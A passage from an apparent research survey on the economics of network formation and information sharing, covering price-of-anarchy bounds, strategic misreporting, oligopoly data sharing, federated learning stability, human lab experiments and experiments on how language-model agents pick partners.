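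A little altruism could also remove the worst equilibrium here. An agent that buys both links loses 2 overall but gives the other two agents a total of 20, so it will buy them if it values a gain to another agent at more than a tenth of a gain to itself. With ten agents, that fraction rises to about half. However, altruism does not improve the worst case in Vetta's games.

Changing how agents are rewarded is less promising. Chen and Waggoner ask whether a designer can always find a decision problem that turns a given set of signals into substitutes, and their answer is largely no. In the exclusive-or example, no reward for predicting whether the bits differ can make one bit useful alone, because seeing one bit does not change the probability that they differ.

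Most of these remedies also require someone to know which agents should connect. Suppose only three of 100 agents hold shares of a key, and only those three want it. Linking all 100 would cost 594 and produce benefits of 30. Testing agents singly or in pairs would reveal nothing, and there are 161,700 possible groups of three. Chen and Waggoner show that this difficulty is general. When signals are substitutes, fast algorithms can choose a set within a budget that achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. When signals are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best value without testing exponentially many combinations. To avoid that search, the operator would need some other clue, such as each agent's description of what its information is part of.

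## Proofs for rival developers, misreporting and pooled training data

Every bound so far assumes that a link carries true information and that no agent is harmed by what another learns. Rival companies' agents may break both assumptions. A lender's agent could distort the sale prices it passes to a competitor, or refuse to share them because a better-informed competitor could take its customers. Some companies already block outside agents altogether.

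### Misreporting and information clubs

Agents that are not rivals can also have a reason to misreport. Pin (2026), in *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs*, studies agents that want to be accurate and also want to match their neighbours. They all try to estimate the same unknown number, θ. Each receives a noisy signal of θ, sends a message to every neighbour and then chooses a number, a. Its payoff is

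−(a − θ)² − γ × (average squared gap between a and its neighbours' choices) − (cost of its links),

where γ is the importance of matching. A link needs the consent of both agents, both pay for it, and agents do not relay what they hear.

The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Pin assumes that the errors are independent, so the signals overlap only because they all concern θ. When all members of a group know the same signals, the expected squared error of each is

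1 / (prior precision + sum of the signals' precisions),

where the prior precision reflects what everyone knows at the start. Each further signal reduces the error by less, as with a flattening benefit function.

Suppose three agents form a line with agent 2 in the middle, and all precisions and γ equal 1. If everyone reports truthfully, agent 1 gives its own signal a weight of 0.3 in its choice, while agent 2, which hears from both sides, gives agent 1's signal a weight of only 0.2. Agent 1 can pull agent 2's choice closer to its own by exaggerating. Its best report is 5/4 of its true signal, so truth-telling is not an equilibrium. Agent 2 could scale down a report that it expected to be exaggerated, but agent 1 would then gain by exaggerating more.

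By Pin's formulas, the exaggeration lowers agent 1's expected loss, before linking costs, only from 0.39 to 0.3875, so an agent that ignored gains of less than 1% would tell the truth.

If agents 1 and 3 also link to each other, all three hear the same signals and want to make the same choice. A false report would only push the others away from the choice agent 1 prefers. Pin proves that truth-telling is an equilibrium whenever the network consists of separate *cliques*, groups in which every member is linked to every other. Truth-telling is never the only equilibrium, because agents that expect meaningless messages ignore them, and then no agent has a reason to send informative ones.

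Honesty can therefore require extra links. The three-agent line is also a star, the most efficient way to connect a group in most of the earlier models. Ten agents need nine links for a star and 45 for a clique. Pin's example shows that a planner cannot assume agents in a star will report honestly, though it does not prove that honesty fails in every star.

The cliques that form can also be the wrong ones. Pin calls a network stable if no group of agents can change its own links and messages so that some members gain and none loses. The most precise agents group together first and add members in order of precision until the next one is not worth the cost of a link. The remaining agents then do the same.

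Take four agents with signal precisions of 4, 4, 1 and 1, a prior precision of 1, and a cost of 0.05 to each agent for each of its links. The stable cliques pair like with like:

| | Loss of each precise agent | Loss of each imprecise agent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like (stable) | 0.161 | 0.383 | 1.089 |
| Mixed pairs | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.867 |

The total loss under the stable pairs is 1.26 times that under the mixed pairs, which are the best way to divide these agents into cliques. A precise signal is worth more to an agent that knows little, but the two precise agents ignore that benefit. No other pairs are stable, so the price of stability is also 1.26. If matching mattered very little, a planner who could enforce honest reports could do slightly better than the mixed pairs by linking the two precise agents to each other and each of them to one imprecise agent. This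 would cut the total loss to about 0.83.

Allowing agents to move together removed the worst equilibrium in the split-key game, but here it causes the loss, because the two precise agents leave their imprecise partners to pair with each other. Payments, which Pin's definition of stability excludes, could prevent this. If each imprecise agent paid its precise partner 0.07, all four would do better in mixed pairs than in the stable ones.

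### When competing firms share

Pin's agents never lose because a neighbour knows more, but competing firms can. Economists have studied firms' incentives to share information in *oligopolies*, markets with a few large sellers. Currarini and Feri survey this work in *Information sharing in oligopoly*. In the standard model, firms decide whether to share information, then receive noisy signals about demand or costs, and then choose their output or prices.

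When firms share information, each learns more about the market, but their choices also become more alike. This hurts firms that compete on output, because if they all learn that demand is strong, they all produce more and drive the price down. Similar choices help firms that compete on price, because each can charge more when the others do.

The most general results in the survey come from a 1996 model by Raith. A firm gains by disclosing information that concerns only itself, such as its own costs, whatever its rivals disclose. If the information concerns demand that all firms face, a firm gains by disclosing it when they compete on price and by concealing it when they compete on output. Even when firms gain by concealing this information, an agreement to pool everything can be profitable if their products differ enough. The products' similarity, measured from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical),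 must be below 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms. This limit is 0.67 for two firms and 0.18 for ten.

Firms can also share in pairs if both agree. Suppose they sell identical products, compete on output and have independent signals about demand. By the survey's formulas, a signal adds an amount proportional to 1/(k + 1)² to the expected profit of each firm that has it, where k is the number of such firms. Leaving out the constant of proportionality, a firm gains 1/4 from a signal that only it has. If two firms swap such signals, each gains 1/9 from each of the two signals, for a total of 2/9. This is less than 1/4, so they would rather not swap.

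If three firms share everything, each has three signals worth 1/16 each, or 0.188 in total. This is still pairwise stable, because a firm that dropped one link would fall to 0.174. One rival would still know its signal, and it would lose access to the other rival's. Dropping both links would bring the firm back to 0.25, but pairwise stability considers only one link at a time. Full sharing among ten firms is also pairwise stable, though it leaves each with 0.083, a third of what it would have if nobody shared.

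A price of anarchy based on these profits would therefore count sharing as the loss, whereas most of the loss in the earlier models came from missing links. But profits leave out customers, and whether sharing is a loss depends on whose payoffs count as social welfare. Currarini and Feri (2013), in *Information Sharing Networks in Linear Quadratic Games*, describe sharing before competition as socially desirable, as long as it isn't used to fix prices or output.

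Overlap also has a different effect between rivals. In the model of Alaa and colleagues, it reduces what an agent can learn from a link. When rivals' signals are correlated, however, two firms that share can better predict what everyone else will do, without telling the others anything. Currarini and Feri work out which networks are pairwise stable for four firms with identical products:

| Correlation between signals | Nobody shares | Three share, one left out | All share |
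|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.62 | stable | stable | stable |
| 0.62 to 0.71 | stable | not stable | stable |
| 0.71 to 0.75 | stable | stable | stable |
| above 0.75 | not stable | stable | stable |

Enough overlap ensures that some firms share, but it can also exclude a firm. Below a correlation of 0.62, the fourth firm does not want to join the other three. Above 0.71, it wants to join, but the others refuse because they already know enough to predict its signal.

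These results assume that firms commit to reporting truthfully. Currarini and Feri note that without this commitment, firms competing on output would have no equilibrium in which they report truthfully, so rivals would need a contract or a way to check each other's data. In their survey, they also find little evidence from real markets, because data on sharing are hard to obtain where sharing is illegal.

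### Competition for access and for exclusive use

An agent can lose from a peer's links in two other ways, even if neither sells anything. The peer may be too busy to pass information on, or the information may be worth less once others have it. *Competition for the access to and use of information in networks* (Möhlmeier, Rusinowska and Tanimura, 2016) models these effects separately. Each link needs both agents' consent and lowers each one's payoff by c. Each agent starts with a different piece of information.

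In the first model, information loses value at each step, as in the connections model, and an agent with more contacts is less likely to reach each of them. Suppose an agent with d contacts reaches each one with probability 1/d, and each step multiplies the value of information by 0.8. With ten agents, the star is pairwise stable only if the link cost c is between about 0.60 and 0.66. With 100 agents, it is not stable for any c. In the original connections model, the star is stable for c between 0.16 and 0.8.

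Here the outer agents, rather than the centre, break up the star, because the centre rarely has time for them. A ring, in which each agent has two contacts, can remain stable however large the group becomes.

In the second model, information such as a tip about an underpriced house loses value when others receive it at the same time, and loses more when they receive it earlier. Researchers have also measured harm from visibility in groups of language models.

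Suppose ten agents each pay 0.3 for every link they have. A tip is worth 0.8 to an agent that alone receives it directly, and 0.5 to an agent that receives it directly along with all the others. A second-hand tip is worth 0.4 if only the centre of a star has seen it before, and 0.1 if everyone else has. When all ten agents are linked to each other, an agent that drops a link saves 0.3 but loses 0.4, because it becomes the last to receive one of the tips. The complete network is therefore stable, with a social welfare of 18. A star would have a welfare of 35.1, so the price of anarchy is at least 1.95.

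The cause is again an externality, but here agents form too many links instead of too few, because a link that gives one agent earlier access makes the information less exclusive for the others. A charge on each link could help, but splitting the cost of links would not.

### Choosing partners for training data

Developers may want to pool data to train a model as well as to answer a question. In *federated learning*, each developer trains the model on its own data and sends only the parameters to a coordinator, which averages them. A hospital can therefore contribute without handing over patient records.

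Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, prove the first constant bound on the price of anarchy for a model of this choice. Each developer joins one group or trains alone, and there is no linking cost. Developer j has n_j samples and wants to estimate the average of its own population, which may differ from the others'. If its group has N samples in total, its expected squared error is

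μ/N + σ² × [(sum of the other members' n_i²) + (sum of the other members' n_i)²] / N²,

where μ is the average noise in a sample and σ² measures how much the populations differ. The first term falls as the group gets more data. The second is the cost of using a model that is partly about someone else's population.

The samples are independent draws, so the datasets never duplicate each other. A partner's data can be unhelpful if they describe the wrong population. Such data would still count as new information under joint entropy, so the bounds of Alaa and colleagues do not cover this case.

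In an example from Donahue and Kleinberg, developer A has 1 sample, B has 8 and C has 15, with μ = 10 and σ² = 1. Donahue and Kleinberg weight each developer's error by its number of samples. The last column weights all developers equally.

| Groups | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C | Weighted total | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all train alone | 10.00 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 30.00 | 11.92 |
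| A with B | 2.69 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 21.78 | 4.49 |
| A with C | 2.38 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 21.88 | 4.27 |
| all together | 1.84 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 21.92 | 3.76 |

An arrangement is stable if no developer wants to move to a group that would accept it. The total weighted by samples is lowest when A joins B, but A prefers C, and C gains from accepting. The only stable arrangement is therefore A with C, and the price of anarchy is 1.0045. If all three developers count equally, the best arrangement is to train together, but B and C would each do very slightly better alone, so that group breaks up. The price of anarchy rises to 1.13 because weighting by samples had obscured most of A's loss.

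Donahue and Kleinberg prove that their weighted ratio is at most 9. In a stable arrangement, no developer's error is higher than the μ/n_j it would have alone. Joining a group can at most halve that error for a developer with a fairly large dataset. A developer with less data can gain more, but its error never falls below σ², which limits the ratio to 9 unless the developer has very few samples. The proof handles developers with very few samples separately, showing that they either belong to a group with enough data or all end up in the same group. If every developer has at least μ/σ² samples, every stable arrangement is optimal.

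This bound takes each developer's data as given. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) lets developers decide how many samples to collect. Each needs to reach a target accuracy and wants to collect as little as possible. An arrangement is stable if no developer can collect less and still reach its target. With k developers, even the best stable arrangement can require about √k times as many samples as the optimum, so the price of stability has no constant bound.

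For example, 100 specialist clinics and a hospital with a broad mix of patients might each need the equivalent of 1,000 samples of their own. A hospital sample is worth a tenth as much to each clinic as one of its own, and vice versa. Clinics' samples are worth nothing to each other. The optimum is for the hospital alone to collect 10,000 samples, which gives everyone enough. But whatever the hospital collects, the clinics make up the rest of what they need, which leaves the hospital with more than it needs. So the hospital collects nothing and the clinics collect 1,000 samples each, or 100,000 in total. This is the only stable arrangement, and it takes ten times as many samples as the optimum.

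Blum and colleagues find a gap of this order whether or not duplicate data count. In the linear version, which the hospital example uses, a sample counts in full even if someone has already collected the same one. In the other, a data point is useful only the first time anyone observes it. Redundancy therefore does not cause the gap. A stable arrangement may not exist if one developer's data reveal how to label another's.

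Standard training methods do not solve the incentive problem. Blum and colleagues tested the usual averaging algorithm and found that many participants would rather cut their contributions, some to as little as 1% of the amount the algorithm assigned them.

Differences in the amount or quality of data can also end a collaboration step by step. In an example from *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021), the developer with the most data has nothing to gain from the others and leaves. The developer with the second-most data could gain only from the one that left, so it leaves too, and so on until everyone trains alone. This would happen if each dataset contained all the smaller ones. If the datasets were instead independent samples from the same population, even the developer with the most data would gain from staying.

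*Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* reaches a similar result for data of differing quality when developers do not all have the same information. In every pure equilibrium, either nobody is willing to collaborate or only the developer with the worst data is. Payments that reward honest reports can restore the optimum. Without payments, checks on the data can make full collaboration an equilibrium with high probability. In Pin's model, everyone knows how precise each agent's information is, so the best-informed agents can find one another and at least some sharing remains.

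None of these developers minds if a partner's model improves, but a competitor might. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) models each firm's profit as depending on the precision of every firm's model. Sharing always makes a firm's own model more precise, but the firm can lose market share if its competitors' models improve too much. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023) finds that two firms have more reason to collaborate when the learning task is harder and when their products are less similar. The finding about product similarity agrees with the results on oligopoly.

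Firms can also limit what they share. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (2024) distinguishes sharing while firms train their models from sharing predictions once the models are in use. Depending on costs, the best contract that both firms would accept may involve sharing at both stages, only during training, or not at all. The analysis excludes payments between the firms. The paper also cites the European Commission's view that companies share too little data partly because they fear losing a competitive edge.

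### Auctions between AI agents

Of the price-of-anarchy analyses, the closest to current AI products is by Trivedi and colleagues, who study a market in which agents bid for prompts instead of forming links. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. Welfare is lost when a strong agent bids so far below its value that a weaker one wins.

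Trivedi and colleagues simulated this market with data on 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare at a typical equilibrium and 98.8% at one chosen to be bad, or a price of anarchy of about 1.01. Their theorem guarantees only 79.9% for the same market. An algorithm, rather than the language models, calculated the bids.

Similarity between agents helps in this market. When one strong general model competed with three weaker, more specialised ones, the market lost 5.1% of its welfare at the bad equilibrium. The loss was only 0.8% in a comparable group with two general models and two weaker ones, because the strong models had to bid closer to their true values. In a linking game, by contrast, two agents with the same knowledge would learn nothing from each other.

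The auction results do not bound the welfare lost when agents choose their own links, because they treat each agent's value for a prompt as fixed. If two agents exchanged information, both might answer better, and their values would rise. A market could therefore reach 99% of the best welfare possible at the fixed values while its agents passed up links that would have improved all their answers.

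## Laboratory experiments with people who form links

The price of anarchy measures the most a group can lose at equilibrium, but a group may never reach an equilibrium. Economists have tested whether people reach one by paying them for each person whose information they can reach and charging them for each link they form. Most of these experiments use the two-way flow model or a one-way version, where only the person who pays for a link receives information through it. With one-way links, the best network is a circle in which each person pays for one link and everyone's information reaches everyone else.

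### How often the predicted networks appear

Falk and Kosfeld (2003), in *It's all about Connections*, put 160 students into groups of four, whose members chose their links simultaneously in each round. Callander and Plott (2002), in *Principles of Network Development and Evolution*, studied twelve groups of six with one-way links and counted a group as settled if it formed the same network three rounds in a row.

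*In Search of Stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2007) reports an experiment in which groups of six played 30 rounds with two-way links. Information was worth 16 points from a direct contact, 12 at two steps and less beyond that, so a star in which the outer members pay for the links was an equilibrium and efficient. In some groups, one person's information was worth twice as much as anyone else's.

*Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments. Groups of 10 and 50 people could add and drop links continuously for six minutes, and the researchers measured welfare in the last 30 seconds. In the two-way version, information lost a tenth of its value at each step, which again made the star efficient.

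| Experiment | Group size | Link cost (value of one person's information) | How often the predicted network appeared | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld, one-way | 4 | 5, 15, 25 (10) | circle in 41%, 52%, 49% of rounds | highest possible in the same rounds |
| Falk and Kosfeld, two-way | 4 | 5, 15 (10) | never | highest possible in 31%, 33% of rounds |
| Callander and Plott, one-way | 6 | 15 cents (20 or 25 cents) | 7 of 12 groups settled on a circle | highest possible in those 7 groups |
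| Goeree and colleagues, identical people | 6 | 24 (16) | never | highest possible in at most 6% of the last five rounds |
| Goeree and colleagues, one high-value person | 6 | 24 (16 or 32) | star in 75% to 83% of the last five rounds | highest possible in the same rounds |
| Choi and colleagues, one-way | 10 | 20 (10) | circle about 25% of the time | 91% of the maximum |
| Choi and colleagues, one-way | 50 | 100 (10) | never | 37% |
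| Choi and colleagues, two-way | 10 | 20 (10) | on average, about 5 link changes away from a star | 88% |
| Choi and colleagues, two-way | 50 | 100 (10) | never | 81% |

People can form a different network from the predicted one and still lose little welfare. In the two-way game of Choi and colleagues, the empty network is an equilibrium, with a welfare of 100 for ten people, compared with 665 for the star. The price of anarchy is therefore 6.7 for ten people, and it is 31 for 50. For the networks that people formed, the same ratio was only 1.14 for ten people and 1.23 for 50.

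The empty network causes the largest losses in the two-way flow model, but it never appeared in the two-way games of Falk and Kosfeld or Goeree and colleagues. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the first minute of each round did not count towards pay, so groups built their first links for free. In simulations that started from those links, agents that always made the most profitable change ended up in a star. Companies that pay for links from the start would not have this advantage, though an operator could offer a free trial.

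People got stuck in the empty network in one of Falk and Kosfeld's one-way games. About 10% of the networks were empty when a link cost 25, and none were when it cost 15. The price of anarchy is 1.5 at the higher cost and 2.5 at the lower one, so people got stuck in the game where the empty network did less damage. At a cost of 25, a link pays off only if the contact already reaches two other people, while at 15 the contact needs to reach only one.

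A group can also settle on an equilibrium with lower welfare than another one. Goeree and colleagues formed some groups with one high-value person and another whose links cost 7 instead of 24. When everyone knew who these people were, 19 of the 20 networks in the last five rounds were stars with the high-value person at the centre and the others paying for the links. Given the experiment's payoffs, that star achieves 88% of the highest possible welfare. The best network is a star in which the person with cheap links is at the centre and pays for every link. It is also an equilibrium, but it never appeared in these groups.

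### Why people depart from the predictions

When two-way links cost 5, the only strict equilibrium in Falk and Kosfeld's game is a star whose centre pays for every link. The centre earns 25 and each of the others earns 40. People may refuse to be the centre because they dislike earning less than the others. Falk and Kosfeld found that people were more likely to change their links after a round with large differences in payoffs, even after controlling for whether their links had been the most profitable choice.

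They also argue that difficulty in deciding who should pay cannot be the whole explanation, because a group at an equilibrium has already settled this. Groups at an equilibrium were still at one in the next round in 126 of 137 cases with one-way links, but in only 11 of 33 with two-way links. However, none of the two-way equilibria was strict, so at least one person could always switch links without losing anything. Some groups may have left equilibrium for that reason rather than because anyone objected to the payoffs.

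The results of Goeree and colleagues better fit the explanation based on unequal payoffs. In a star of identical people, the centre earns 80 and the others earn 40. If the centre is the high-value person, the others earn 56, which narrows the gap. Groups still needed practice to form this star, which appeared in only 10% to 25% of the first five rounds. Envy made ordinary members more likely to change their links in most versions of the game, but had no significant effect when only the high-value person differed from the rest. People were also more likely to keep their links when the group's total earnings were high.

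Too little inertia can also prevent a group from settling. In the identical groups, about three of the six people were still changing their links in each of the last five rounds. When everyone moves at once, two people may both drop a link because each expects the other to keep one. In Callander and Plott's experiments, only two of five groups settled when people chose simultaneously, while six of seven settled when people could adjust their links during each round. Five of the 30 people in the simultaneous groups bought only their own link in a circle in every round, whether or not it was the most profitable choice. Callander and Plott interpret this as an attempt to teach the others.

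In large groups, people also use misleading shortcuts. Choi and colleagues estimate that in one-way groups of 50, about a fifth of choices were attempts to link to the person with the most links. That person may not reach many others, because reach depends on where the links lead. These groups often broke apart. On average, the largest part in which everyone could reach everyone else contained only about half the members.

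In two-way groups of 50, people competed to be the centre, which earns 451 points in a star, while everyone else earns 308. Some bought many links early to attract others, then gradually dropped them to save money. The most connected person lost about 60 points on average, although anyone could earn 10 by forming no links. Most of this spending came early in the round, so the 81% welfare figure largely excludes it.

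### When people also produce information

*Individual Search and Social Networks* (Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2013) tested the law of the few with 152 people in groups of four. Each person chose how much information to produce, at 5 points per unit, and whom to link to. A link gave access only to what that contact had produced. Someone working alone would produce 12 units, and at equilibrium the whole group also produces 12 in total.

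A few producers did emerge, and people who produced more attracted more links. There were fewer hubs when links cost 24 or 36 points than when they cost 10. When one person could produce information for 3 points per unit instead of 5, that person was more likely to be a hub, as the theory predicts. However, groups produced more than 12 units in total, and the excess grew as links became more expensive.

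The groups also earned less at every linking cost than they would have in even the least efficient equilibrium. When a link costs 36, the only equilibrium has one hub and a welfare of 648. The highest possible welfare is 662, so the price of anarchy is 1.02. People lost more than this because they were not at an equilibrium. A bound on losses at equilibrium can therefore understate an actual group's losses.

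Goyal and colleagues attribute the loss to the hub's position, because at equilibrium the hub earns 144 while each of the others earns 168. Hubs responded by producing less information than predicted, and the others made up the difference. When links were expensive, people dropped their links to hubs that produced too little. This left isolated individuals and pairs, each producing a lot of information that others could have used.

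Hubs do not always emerge in larger groups. Moisan, Choi and Goyal's *Large Scale Experiments on Networks* describes experiments on communication and trading with 8 to 100 people. The networks had few links, but some were centralised and unequal while others were dispersed and equal.

### Sharing information before a guessing game

Even free links can be worth refusing. In *Transmission and use of information in network games* (Currarini, Feri and colleagues, 2023), 360 people in groups of four guessed a number equal to 5 plus four hidden values, each either 1 or −1. Each person saw one of the values. Two people could link only if both agreed, and the link showed each the other's value.

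Everyone earned more for a guess closer to the true number. In the first version of the game, people also gained by guessing close to the others' average, and in the second by guessing far from it. In the third, the others' guesses did not matter. The theory predicts that people will share with everyone in the first and third versions. In the second, where people want to differ from the others, it predicts that they will share only with people who have fewer links than they do, so no links will remain.

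People mostly shared as predicted when they wanted to match the others or could ignore them. In those versions, 69% to 79% made the predicted choice about all three possible links. But they shared far too much when they gained by differing from the others. When the network started empty, 66% wanted all three links and only 14% wanted none. In a star, 83% of the outer members kept a link they should have cut.

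Risk-averse people were more likely to share when they should not have, perhaps because another person's value makes the outcome less uncertain. Currarini and colleagues also suggest that people simply like being informed, but find that nearly all the extra links were worth having, given how people later used the information. In theory, someone who wants to differ from the others should move their guess by 3 for each unit of a value that nobody else has seen. People moved it by only about 1.2, so they lost little by giving up exclusive information.

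This also changes which network is better for the group. Under the experiment's payoff formula, people who play the equilibrium earn an average of 100.5 points each if nobody shares and 100 if everyone does. With participants' actual average reactions, they would earn about 99.1 without sharing and 99.9 with it. A planner who assumed that people use information optimally would therefore choose the wrong network for these participants.

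### Which departures could apply to software agents

An agent that maximises its own payoff ignores whether others earn more, so it could remain the centre of a star that people would abandon. But a company may tell its agent to stop if the agent pays for every link while a rival's pays for none. Language models could also have learned a dislike of unequal payoffs from human writing, though only experiments on the models can show whether they have. Risk aversion may also depend on how developers train or instruct an agent.

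Software that can see a whole network of 50 can easily work out whom each link reaches, so it doesn't need to use the number of links as a shortcut. But agents that belong to rival companies would rarely see the whole network. When Choi and colleagues showed people only the part of a one-way network that affected their own payoff, large groups broke apart even more.

AI agents could have the same problems with timing and competition for the centre, since neither depends on human psychology. Copies of one model that see the same network and react at the same moment could all drop a link that the group needs. Having them act at different times would help, as it seems to have helped people. If the centre earns more than the others, several agents may pay for links to win that position, although only one can have it.

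None of these experiments varies how much people's information overlaps. Falk and Kosfeld pay a fixed amount for each person reached, so the value of linking is constant by design. Goyal and colleagues use a benefit that levels off, but it still depends on the sum of what different people produce. Currarini and colleagues chose unrelated values because correlation would have made behaviour harder to interpret. The experiments therefore do not show whether people avoid paying for information they already have, or whether overlap keeps groups from forming their first links.

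The ten-agent example in Alaa and colleagues' model would provide a direct test, because at a linking cost of 0.3 the empty network is an equilibrium with overlap but not without it. An experimenter could give groups of ten people these payoffs, vary only the overlap, and see whether more groups fail to connect with overlap than without it.

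## Experiments on how language-model agents choose their links

Unlike the experiments with people, most experiments with language-model agents leave out the price of a link, the value of the information it brings, or both. They show which partners the agents prefer, but only a few can show whether agents weigh a link's value against its price.

### Popularity, similarity and shared contacts

In the earliest of these experiments, agents joined a network one at a time and picked another agent to link to. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) describes how each newcomer was shown who was already linked to whom. In networks of 200 agents, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all picked well-connected agents more often than they would have by choosing at random. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models, had the weakest preference for well-connected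 agents.

The paper also fits a curve to the number of links per agent, and interprets a steeper curve in the newer models as a sign of more hubs. But a steeper curve normally means fewer hubs, which is how the paper interprets it when comparing prompts. The agents' individual choices are therefore better evidence that newer models favour popular partners more.

Agents also preferred partners who shared contacts with them or resembled them. When Papachristou and Yuan gave each agent a hobby, a favourite colour and a home town, a shared colour attracted links about as strongly as a shared hobby. A shared lucky number had little effect. In a network of Facebook friends, agents favoured people who shared their contacts and people like themselves, but in a company's network they favoured managers and people unlike themselves.

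Links in these experiments had no cost or payoff, so no choice could be a mistake. If links had a cost, a preference for popular partners could help the group, because newcomers who all link to the most popular agent will build a star, which is often the efficient network. A preference for contacts' contacts could waste links, because an agent can already reach them. A direct link to one of them adds nothing in the two-way flow model. In the connections model with δ = 0.8, it adds 0.16, while a link to an agent that was out of reach adds at least 0.8. A preference for similar agents could also waste links, because they are more likely to hold the same information.

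### Choosing collaborators for a task

Later experiments gave agents tasks that they could do better with the right partners. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used two such tasks. In the first, agents answered questions about passages from old books. The researchers split the evidence for each question into five snippets and gave each agent one. In the second, agents debated everyday questions, such as whether language apps can make someone fluent, before giving their final answers.

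The network starts with four agents, two of each type. The types differ in their model or in the role their instructions give them. A program called the administrator then runs 100 steps in which the network grows. In a quarter of the steps, a new agent proposes links to three existing ones. In another quarter, three existing agents propose links to a new one. In the rest, existing agents propose links to each other. The sender writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver, which accepts or refuses. A receiver that accepts also decides how much text, how many extra rounds of conversation and how much reasoning to devote to the link.

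Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe a testbed of 100 agents. But with their default settings, only about half of the 100 steps add an agent, so a typical run would end with about 54.

The receiver pays nothing for a link. It is instructed to judge only the sender's reliability, based on how persuasive, representative and confident the pitch is. The printed prompt includes the sender's snippet but not the receiver's own, so the receiver may have no way to tell whether the sender's evidence is new to it. With five snippets among 54 agents, about eleven agents would hold each one, so roughly one in five potential partners would offer the receiver evidence it already has.

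Agents also have little control over how much they link in total, because the administrator rescales the weights of the new links so that every step adds the same amount of communication. If all the receivers in a step offered very little, the administrator would scale up their offers. The empty network, which causes the largest losses in much of the theory, therefore cannot last here.

The administrator's sampling rule also favours agents of the type that is already prominent. The chance that it picks a given type to receive a proposal is

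(weight of the type's incoming links + 1.5 × number of its agents) / (the same sum for both types).

Near the end of a run, a type with half the agents and 70% of the incoming weight would receive about 66% of the proposals. A similar rule applies to senders. The rule can turn a small lead into a large one, but it would not favour either type on average if agents treated both alike, so a lead that recurs from run to run must come from the agents' decisions.

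Zhang and Krishnamurthy show that the networks differ from a random graph in which every pair has the same chance of a link. A growing network would differ from such a graph whatever the agents chose, because older agents have had more chances to form links. Running the same administrator with receivers that accept at random would show more clearly what the agents' choices contribute.

Stronger models usually became more central than weaker ones from the same family. This happened with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two versions of Gemini, and two of Llama. Proprietary models also tended to become more central than open ones. But the receiver sees the name of the sender's model, so it may be responding to the model's reputation rather than to what the sender wrote.

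An agent's role could matter more than its model. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Explainers became more central than Verifiers, and in debates Proponents became more central than Opponents. Explainers and Proponents kept their leads when the researchers gave them a weaker model. An agent whose job is to explain may write a more inviting pitch than one whose job is to check.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. The share of correct answers rose when the more reliable agents were central and fell when the less reliable ones were. Every agent in this test ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the difference in reliability did not come from the strength of the model.

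The researchers then weakened the links from the favoured type to the other. In question answering, accuracy rose by what they call a modest amount when the favoured agents were the less reliable type, and gradually declined when they were the more reliable type. The researchers also recommend strengthening the links of reliable agents, but their experiment only weakened links, so it did not test that advice directly.

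Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, under certain assumptions, each type's share of the communication settles at a single stable value, which they call an equilibrium. Their predictions of how the share changes over time are off by 10% to 11% on average. The agents have no payoffs, so this is not a Nash equilibrium, and the experiment cannot be used to calculate a price of anarchy.

### Games with payoffs

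In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues gave agents payoffs but charged nothing for links. Eight agents running small models each started with a dollar. In each of 16 rounds, an agent could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. Agents then had chances to keep, drop or add links.

In groups where all agents used the same model, Mistral agents always paid and Llama 3 agents paid at least 86% of the time. Gemma 3 agents paid between 19% and 76% of the time, depending on the starting network, and Phi-3 agents paid between 32% and 43% of the time. The groups that paid more also added links, while the Gemma 3 groups lost them.

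An agent gains nothing in the same round from paying, so one that cared only about its own payoff in that round would never pay. Yet agents told to maximise their own wealth paid 89% of the time, compared with 65% under neutral instructions. Paying could still be sensible, because the agents did not know how many rounds remained and a partner that received nothing might drop the link. The researchers had also told agents to base their link decisions on the other agent's last action, so the instructions largely supplied the rule the agents appear to follow.

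A test with both a stated linking cost and a computed optimum comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToMPO*. Agents first choose their links, which need the consent of both sides, and then how much effort to make. Each agent's payoff is

a × effort − effort²/2 + s × effort × (total effort of its linked agents) − c × (number of its links),

where a is the agent's productivity and s is how much linked agents' efforts reinforce each other. In one version, eight agents play with a = 1, s = 0.05 and c = 0.2.

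With these numbers, an agent without links does best with an effort of 1 and earns 0.5, so the empty network has a welfare of 4. No other network does better. Forming all 28 links, for example, would give a welfare of only 2.13, even if the agents chose the efforts that were best for the group. Self-interested agents would not form any links either, because at equilibrium efforts a link adds at most about 0.12 to either agent's payoff, which is less than the link cost of 0.2 for each agent. The empty network is therefore also the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1.

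Some of the language models still lost heavily. Zhang and colleagues report welfare divided by the number of rounds played, which was 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.2 for Qwen3-235B. A negative figure means the agents would have done better with no links and an effort of 1 each. Too many links could explain the negative figure, since a fully linked group with an effort of 1 each has a welfare of −4.4, but badly chosen efforts could also contribute. In most of the theory, by contrast, self-interested agents form too few links.

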